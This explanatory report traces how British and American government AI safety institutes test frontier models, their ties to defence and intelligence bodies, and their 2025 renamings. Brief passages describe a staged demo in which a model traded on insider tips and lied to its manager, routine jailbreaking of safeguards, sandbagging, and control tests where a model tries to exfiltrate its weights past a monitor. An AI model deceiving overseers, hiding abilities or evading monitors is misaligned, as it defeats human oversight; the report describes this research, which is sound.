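# Government AI safety institutes: their turn to national security and their likely role in a war

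## What government AI safety institutes were set up to do, 2023–2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Other governments copied the idea. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, includes Japan's institute in the "first wave" with these two, and by November 2024 ten such bodies had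 formed an international network.

Neither body started out as part of the armed forces, and neither could stop a company from releasing a model. But within about a year both had ready access to intelligence and defence officials, and both tested models for skills that matter in war, such as breaking into computers. What such a body can see, stop and publish largely determines whether it would slow down a government that wanted to use AI in a war, speed it up, or be left out. The founders settled most of these powers before the end of 2024.

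### Frontier models and the case for testing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government used roughly that definition in October 2023 and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, as the law firm Wiggin reported in *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI*. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one thing, such as play chess. Most frontier models are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text. Through this training, the models learn to write, program, answer questions about chemistry and do much else. Developers do not choose each ability, and often do not know its extent until someone tests for it.

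In 2023 most of that testing happened inside the companies that stood to profit from a release. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that became the institute, warned of companies "marking their own homework". The UK government also argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge. To check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, testers have to know which steps are hard.

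### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. This starts with an agreement on access, which took some negotiation in Britain. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street and agreed to let British officials test their models before release. Nobody had worked out what this meant in practice, as TIME reported in *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run the model. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same demand from others.

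The officials soon realised they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, and dropped the request. They still worried that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves.

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out what its testers need, beyond a chat interface, to test a model well. They want a version that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They also want to switch off the other safeguards, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. Without these, a tester may measure how reliably a model refuses and miss what it could do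 for someone who got round the refusals.

According to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute cannot test every model, so it chooses them by rough signs of risk, chiefly the computing power used in training and how widely available the model will be. Much of its testing concerns misuse, meaning help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Testers measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than without it. In many cases, early tests found that a web search gave users about the same information as a language model. In some, the model could coach a user through a problem in a way that a search engine cannot, though it was also frequently wrong.

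Testers also check for abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as whether a model can copy itself across the internet, deceive the people running it, or create AI more capable than itself. For the Bletchley summit, the research group Apollo Research built a demonstration in which a model played a stock trader at a failing firm. The model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. The institute cautioned that a single staged example cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen in real use.

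The early programme also covered harms unrelated to security. When testers told a language model about a teenager who liked French and history, it recommended a career in diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

The tests range from quick to very slow. In the quickest, software sends the model hundreds of questions and a second model grades the answers. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies are the slowest. Much like drug trials, they compare two groups, one attempting a task with the model and the other with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

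In 2024 the British institute was piloting a system that arranged these methods in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a write-up. If these show a worrying jump in ability, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work and some red teaming. A serious finding leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. Release dates are usually close, so staff write as much as possible in advance, including the form of the final report. A government in a hurry could therefore have a first answer within two weeks, but it would be the least reliable one. The institute warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

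An institute gives the developer its findings before release, shares what it judges it can with ministers, officials and partner governments, and publishes a selection. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tune a model to pass its tests. In May 2024 it published test results but declined to say which models it had tested, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In October 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security.

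A developer may ignore the British institute's findings. Under the British government's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment, and the institute bears no responsibility for the decision to release. Ministers hoped that companies would act where governments found risks, but gave the institute no power to make them. The rest of the field worked the same way. In *Under the radar* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute described evaluations as voluntary and subject to company discretion, and argued that they cannot establish a model's safety without other tools, such as incident reporting.

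### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, which was unusually direct for a new team. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. More important for testing, nine leading companies separately agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, as Hogarth (2024) recounted in the progress report *AI Safety Institute*. On the second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new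 AI Safety Institute* included statements of support from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The institute took over only the taskforce's research and testing. Finding new uses for AI in the public sector stayed elsewhere in the department. This division was sensible for a body that has to report unwelcome findings, although the government also expected the institute's safety work to make wider adoption easier.

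The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money. It also gave the institute priority access to public supercomputers. Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the figure above 30 in May. By October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff.

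The institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. Most of these were already on the market. TIME could identify at least three that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute was part of a government department, not a regulator, and had no legal powers. Its access depended entirely on the companies' promises. The Labour government elected in 2024 planned to put it on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it would need.

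### The American centre

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Following the order, the Commerce Department set up the American centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known for more than a century for its measurement work in the physical sciences. NIST writes voluntary standards for industry. Bloomberg Government, in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), described it as a "nonregulatory agency" with supporters in both parties.

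NIST was a respected agency but a poorly funded one. It got $10 million to establish its AI safety institute in fiscal year 2024, while its overall budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Biden asked Congress for $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work the following year, including the institute, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*. TIME found the staff working in mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado and put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American one's. That ratio is rough, since it compares Britain's initial investment with a single year's American funding, but the gap was certainly large.

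The centre did research, testing and guidance for industry, and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations helped with the guidance. Like its British counterpart, it could not compel anyone to do anything. It had also not been authorised by Congress. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to authorise it before the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* by the Washington think tank CSIS, but Congress did not act in time. Companies rarely lobby for a government body that inspects their products. These companies most likely did so because the centre had no power to penalise them and could offer voluntary standards and test results from a source that customers trust, both of which they wanted.

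### The 2024 access agreements and the first joint test

On 29 August 2024 the American centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would also research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

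Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, said in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the signed agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The two governments had already agreed, in April 2024, to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff, as set out in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Their first published joint test was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team ran its own tests during a limited period of access, and the two compared methods and findings. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on practice tasks and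 read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then fixed the prompts and software and ran the full set of tests. For comparison, they ran the same tasks on the previous Sonnet and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The main scores, from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, were these:

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
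|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | American centre | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks | British institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | American centre | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | British institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | British institute | 47% | 35% |

The two models' scores on the 40 public challenges differed by only one solved challenge, and NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. In biology, the model scored well below human experts on most types of question, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the American testers gave it bioinformatics software. The British institute also ran biology tests but withheld the results.

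The clearest finding was that testers could get past the safeguards. The American testers did so in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The British testers, who also had private jailbreaks, did so routinely. Both groups noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

Anthropic had these findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the public got them on 19 November. The report opens with a disclaimer that nobody should read the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. This was the first joint test of a frontier model by two governments, and it placed no condition on the release even though it found that the safeguards did not hold. The published findings do not show whether Anthropic changed anything in response. TIME observed that the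 British institute often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers a second joint test, which followed in December. Scores like these go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests into 2025, reports that models were by then completing half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

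### Intelligence and defence links from the start

Security officials were involved in Britain's AI safety work from the beginning, so it would be misleading to describe what happened after 2024 as their takeover of a safety project. The British taskforce named seven people to its first advisory board in September 2023, and three of them came from the national security establishment: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser responsible for intelligence and defence; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board carried over to the new institute. In its founding paper for the institute, the government put both safety and security within the institute's scope and promised that it would draw on defence and intelligence expertise when it assessed national security risks.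 TIME found AI researchers and national-security officials working together on the tests.

In those arrangements, intelligence officials gave the institute advice and expertise. The founding paper did not give the institute the job of helping the armed forces or intelligence agencies use AI. The American institute's role was less clearly separated from that work.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. It gave the American centre the job of safety-testing new frontier models, according to TIME, and of working on classified evaluations with the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Defense Department. A month later, on 20 November, the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to carry out part of the memorandum. Its founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S.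 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The centre chaired the group. Its members were to contribute expertise and equipment, develop new tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

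The subjects for testing included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". NIST gave the taskforce two purposes, to keep America's lead in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Neither is about restraining the United States itself. The taskforce might well discover that a model is too unreliable for military use, but looking for such problems was not one of its purposes.

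### Brake, enabler or bypassed

When a government wants its military to use a frontier model, a testing body acts as a *brake* if it can delay, stop or set conditions on the deployment, or make it harder by reporting risks. It acts as an *enabler* if its tests, tools or advice make military deployment faster or more effective. It is *bypassed* if others make the deployment decisions without it.

The same body can restrain AI and enable its use, even with the same piece of work. Defenders can use a model's score on hacking challenges as a warning, and attackers can use it to choose a model. CSIS made a more favorable version of this point in 2024, using the risk-management analogy that cars have brakes to slow them down, but drivers go faster because they have them. Kelly argued similarly that safety promotes trust and trust promotes adoption. This seems right, but the analogy assumes that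 the brakes work, and whether a testing body can slow anything down depends on its powers.

To act as a brake, a body needs four things. It needs access to the model, so that it can produce findings. It needs the power to delay deployment, because otherwise those who want to deploy the model can ignore those findings. It needs freedom to report, which can partly make up for a lack of formal power, since a published warning makes deployment politically harder. And it needs independence from those who want to deploy, or it may never issue the warning. A body with only access is close to a pure enabler, because its findings go to the people who want to use the model and nobody else can act on them.

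At the end of 2024 the two bodies scored as follows. These are judgements, and the "partly" entries cover a good deal of ground.

| Condition | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Mostly | Partly |
| Power to delay it | No | No |
| Freedom to report | Partly | Partly |
| Independence from those who want to deploy | Partly | Partly |

The British institute was ahead of the American centre on access. It had promises from the main developers and more than a year of practice, but no model weights and no legal right to any model. The American centre had non-binding agreements with two companies and had taken part in two published tests. However, most of the developers are in the United States, and TIME thought the American centre was better placed to secure access on its own if necessary.

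Neither body had the power to impose delays on companies, and neither had been given a say in what its own country's armed forces deploy.

Both could publish, within limits. The joint report on Sonnet describes weak safeguards more frankly than a company probably would in its own publicity. But the British institute released only part of its results, citing security and intellectual property, and the American centre's agreements did not require it or the companies to publish anything. Classified work with the NSA would limit publication further, and a finding that only cleared officials can read puts no public pressure on anyone. It might still influence decisions inside government if those officials take it seriously.

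Independence is the hardest to score, because the companies and the armed forces might each want to deploy a model. Public money kept both bodies clear of the companies' commercial interests, but British officials came out of the argument over model weights believing that it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Neither body answered to a defence minister. The British institute sat in a science department and the American centre in a commerce department, and the American centre chaired the taskforce on which the Pentagon had a seat.

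No law protected any of this, so a new government could easily change it. Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

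## Britain renames its institute, February 2025

On 14 February 2025, twenty-five days after Trump rescinded Biden's order, the British science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute's work changed less than its name. By the end of 2025 it had stopped working on bias, started working on crime, and increased its work on how people might lose control of AI. The renaming had looked like a turn towards the military because Kyle announced it at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders.

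### What Kyle announced

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its scientists would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. They would not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". The UK Government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added fraud and child sexual abuse to the list of risks.

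Kyle also named the institute's partners in government:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, meaning scientific skills that people can put to good or harmful use.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, would lend its expertise on attacks.
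- The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would do research with a new criminal misuse team inside the institute, including on AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

The institute was also to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Kyle had just cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof of how suddenly AI can advance. The wider remit gave the institute access to more models, since nobody needs a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. But the government would share the test results with allies and not with the public.

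Kyle offered the institute no power over releases, and promised that its testing was not a barrier to market access or a "blocker to innovation". In July a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

Kyle said in his Munich speech that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The press release, which journalists received before the speech, doesn't mention loss of control. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Fortune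 published the article at 12:01 a.m. London time, before Kyle spoke.

On 24 February, Kyle returned to the subject in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), warning of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He repeated the warning the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). So the government never announced that it was dropping loss of control as a concern.

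### The work before and after

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", a few paragraphs after the announcement of a new team. The simplest way to test this claim is to compare the institute's work in November 2024, when its leaders reviewed their first year, with what it had done by December 2025.

| | By November 2024 | By December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested since founding | 16 | More than 30 |
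| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Core work | Core work |
| Crime | No dedicated team | Team working with the Home Office |
| Bias | Some early tests | Dropped |
| Other effects on society | Tests and grants | Tests, plus a new research area |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous abilities | Tests, plus research on prevention |

The institute did lose its work on bias. It had tested for bias in its early days, with the experiment on career advice for richer and poorer teenagers, and Meyer points out that Sunak's government had given it this task. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. Kyle replied in the written statement that the science department handled bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports people who develop remedies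 for bias. That support is useful, but it is different from testing the newest models for bias before release, and Kyle did not say who would now do that testing.

Meyer also predicted, wrongly, that the institute would stop watching other risks to society. The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and "societal resilience". The last of these was new for 2025 and includes over-reliance on AI, upheaval in the job market and unstable markets in which many AI agents interact. Researchers working on human influence study whether chatbots can manipulate people, and the risks when users form one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot.

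The institute expanded its research on loss of control, and within weeks of the renaming it was hiring for two teams on the problem, as it explained in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The Control team assumes that a model may be working against its users, and looks for monitoring and restrictions that would still work if it is. To test these safeguards, the team built ControlArena, a set of software environments that imitate a leading developer's code and infrastructure. Some researchers play a hostile model, for example by trying to smuggle out the model's weights, and others check whether their safeguards catch the attempt.

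The Alignment team works on the harder problem of making AI systems that do not attempt harm in the first place. It focused initially on honesty, since a system that deceives its makers can hide its other flaws. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a claim about a system holds if its training has fully converged. It also needs separate evidence that real training gets that far. In its agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team said that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI.

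The institute also built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to sneak weights out of a system while finishing an ordinary job, without a second model noticing. By December, the institute had also run experiments to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025).

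The government and the institute described some of this work differently. In March they opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 each. The UK Government press release focused on national security, misuse, public confidence and the adoption of AI across the economy. The institute described the fund as part of its response to both misuse and loss of control. Much of the older safety agenda survived, but ministers' statements did not make that clear.

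The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion settlement for AI, which covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly over those years, the institute's share is £60 million a year. The £100 million of 2023 is a poor baseline for comparison because it was a start-up sum, but ministers were clearly not winding the institute down.

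The institute kept publishing research after it was renamed. In 2024 it had withheld its biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, included biology results. The report draws on two years of testing, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* highlighted the report's finding that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as people with only the internet. The institute also published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people.

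So Kyle's statement is true of the institute's central work, testing models for dangerous abilities, but not of bias or crime. It also understates the new research on prevention. Beaumont did not repeat the statement, and wrote in December that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

### What the defence partnership covers

A partnership with Dstl could mean that the institute helps the Ministry of Defence understand what enemies might do with frontier models, or that it tests the models British forces use. The difference matters a great deal for the institute's likely role in a war. The evidence through the end of 2025 points to the first meaning.

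Official descriptions of the partnership all concern threats to Britain. Kyle's speech and the letter to Onwurah both give its subject as dual-use scientific capability. The institute's research agenda defines dual-use science by the risk that people will misuse systems that are very good at scientific tasks. In November 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the purpose of working with Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre was to prepare for AI-related incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

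The link also predated the new name. Before the renaming, the government had set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research to improve cyber defences, and its partners included Dstl, GCHQ and the institute, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Kyle's letter describes the institute's scientists' work with Dstl in the present tense, as already under way.

Meanwhile the armed forces had their own system for checking AI, set out in a 2024 rulebook called JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains how it works. Each of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the nuclear weapons maker AWE, names a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers make sure that their organisation has proper procedures, but do not test or certify anything themselves. Each year they submit a statement with evidence that an auditor could check.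 Staff handle most risks at the lowest suitable level, while new, contentious or higher-risk uses may need a minister's approval.

That report does not mention the AI Security Institute. It comes closest when it suggests that buyers can use supplier questionnaires from the science department, the institute's parent. Yet the forces expected to use the kind of model that the institute tests. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in June 2025 that military uses "from the frontline to the back office" might include large language models (Pollard (2025), in *Armed Forces*). In October, Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, added that AI bought from outside must meet the same JSP 936 standards as the ministry's own. The ministry therefore routinely bypassed the institute on military deployment, even without an emergency.

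This is less certain than it sounds, for two reasons. The institute does not publish the details of its dual-use science work, so outsiders cannot check how far it goes. Dstl is also both the institute's partner and one of the 17 defence organisations that must vouch for their own AI, so its staff could easily carry findings from one role to the other.

The institute's cyber work could also help the armed forces in another way. To find out how dangerous a model is at hacking, testers have to get its best performance, so they give it better tools, rewrite its instructions and sometimes train it further. In its agenda, the institute said its own AI agent held the top result on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. A military cyber unit would want much the same performance from a model. Nothing published in 2025 shows that such a unit used the institute's work, but doing so would be a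 much smaller step than setting up a new testing programme for weapons.

### Competing explanations for the new name

The government said that the new name better described the work the institute was already doing. Kyle told ITN, as Brooksl reported, that the aim was to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". There is good evidence for this. Intelligence officials had sat on the advisory board since 2023, and the institute designed the tests it published in May 2024 to find out whether models could undermine national security, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). But the institute could have taken a more accurate name without dropping bias from its work, and the wish for accuracy does not explain why Kyle acted that week.

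Many observers thought the Trump administration had influenced the renaming. A few days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) mentioned the speech when it reported on 13 February that the renaming was coming. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer saw a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The announcement's wording fits this reading, since a promise to leave bias and free speech alone would please an administration hostile to diversity programmes.

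The growth agenda was just as visible. Ministers put growth in the title of the press release, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the trade paper Computing, joked that Labour's plans for the economy were now free of "pesky ethics". Some who wanted faster adoption were still disappointed. Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it should have created an "AI Solutions Institute".

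All the evidence for American influence is circumstantial. The timing and wording suited Washington, but we can infer little from that about what Kyle intended. American influence also explains the announcement much better than what happened over the following year. A government that only wanted to please Vance would hardly have gone on to fund research into keeping superintelligent machines honest. The government's account is probably right about the core work, but politics probably did much to determine when Kyle announced the change and which subjects were dropped.

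The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the partnership with Dstl. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took it as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that these models are a security risk because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data, and that a quick check "under the banner of security" could therefore declare a system safe before it was ready. Khlaaf wanted people independent of the companies to carry out safety-critical evaluation.

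Khlaaf was right that the government wanted frontier AI in the armed forces. Narayan (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence* in March, still placed the institute's work alongside an agenda for AI-enabled defence. As far as the public record shows, the superficial approval that Khlaaf feared did not happen in 2025. Ilott and Leung had said that the institute never endorses a model as safe, and the armed forces did not ask it to. But Khlaaf also called for independent evaluation, and that part of the objection still applies. If the ministry checks its own AI, there is no such evaluation, and the institute's absence from military testing is part of the problem.

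In Munich, Kyle may have been doing what political scientists call securitisation. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts that this justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. The threat may or may not be real. Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".

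Kyle's speech partly follows this pattern. He named a threat, from hostile states, criminals and possibly AI itself, and something to protect, "our people, their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability which underpins it". But he did not call for emergency measures. Someone who describes an outcome as catastrophic and to be avoided "at all costs", as Kyle did, would normally ask for unusual powers. He instead assured companies that testing would not get in their way.

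According to the theory, a fully successful move would have brought more secrecy, less attention to harms that do not sound like threats, exceptional powers, and a transfer of decisions to security officials. The institute did drop bias from its programme, and the results on foreign models were secret from the start. It also ran crisis exercises with national security partners during 2025, which brought it closer to them. But it gained no exceptional powers, and it was still part of the science department at the end of the year.

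## The United States turns its institute into a standards centre, 2025

The American institute survived Trump's cancellation of Biden's order, but its future was uncertain for the next four months. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept most of the old testing work and took on a new job, measuring China's AI against America's.

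### Months of doubt

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The institute's staff were left out of the Paris summit the following week. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire 497 people, from a workforce that Fortune (2025) put at roughly 3,400. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that the administration was targeting probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. The institute was barely a year old and most of its staff were probationary, and Fortune judged it "effectively done for".

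Two weeks later the institute still existed. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed its survival to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry and the technical expertise of its staff. Elon Musk also had a conflict of interest, because his cost-cutting team, DOGE, threatened the institute, while his AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with it when Biden was president. Nobody had announced this agreement, which was in addition to the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was unclear whether xAI had ever offered a model for testing. Anthropic said that both the American and the British institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release.

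The institute's defenders also had a new argument, based largely on competition with China. After DeepSeek's success in January shook American technology stocks, Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that a government facing a near-equal rival should keep whatever helped innovation and trust in AI. It wanted Trump to make the institute a permanent part of his AI plans. The administration eventually settled on a similar argument for a safety body.

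Meanwhile the institute, like Britain's, was moving away from work on bias. In March NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists who work with the institute. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, citing a report in Wired, noted that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier terms had encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce.

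Officials considered at least one other name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that, under an early draft of the press release, the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. The final version dropped "safety" from the name and substantially changed the international work.

### Lutnick's task list

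Lutnick announced the change on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said that the centre would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory". The promise to remove limits was also beside the point, because the institute had never had the power to impose them.

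The list of tasks under the statement is more informative. It is best compared with Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which set out the institute's old role.

| Task in June 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Be industry's main contact in government | Continued |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers | Continued |
| Lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Continued, with narrower wording |
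| Help write guidelines and voluntary standards | Continued, with the emphasis on security |
| Coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies | Continued |
| Compare American and adversary AI, and track the use of foreign AI | New |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | New |
| Resist foreign regulation of American technology | New |

Some of the language in Lutnick's statement that sounded most like Trump's came from Biden's 2024 national security memorandum. The Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) records that the memorandum had already made the Commerce Department the "primary" contact for AI developers. The law firm Covington (2024) summarised the testing the memorandum ordered as "voluntary, unclassified, pre-deployment safety testing". Lutnick kept "voluntary" and "unclassified",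 left out "pre-deployment", and used "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The omission did not stop developers from submitting models before release. But a warning is valuable only if the testing happens before release, because once a model is public, people are already exposed to any risk a tester finds.

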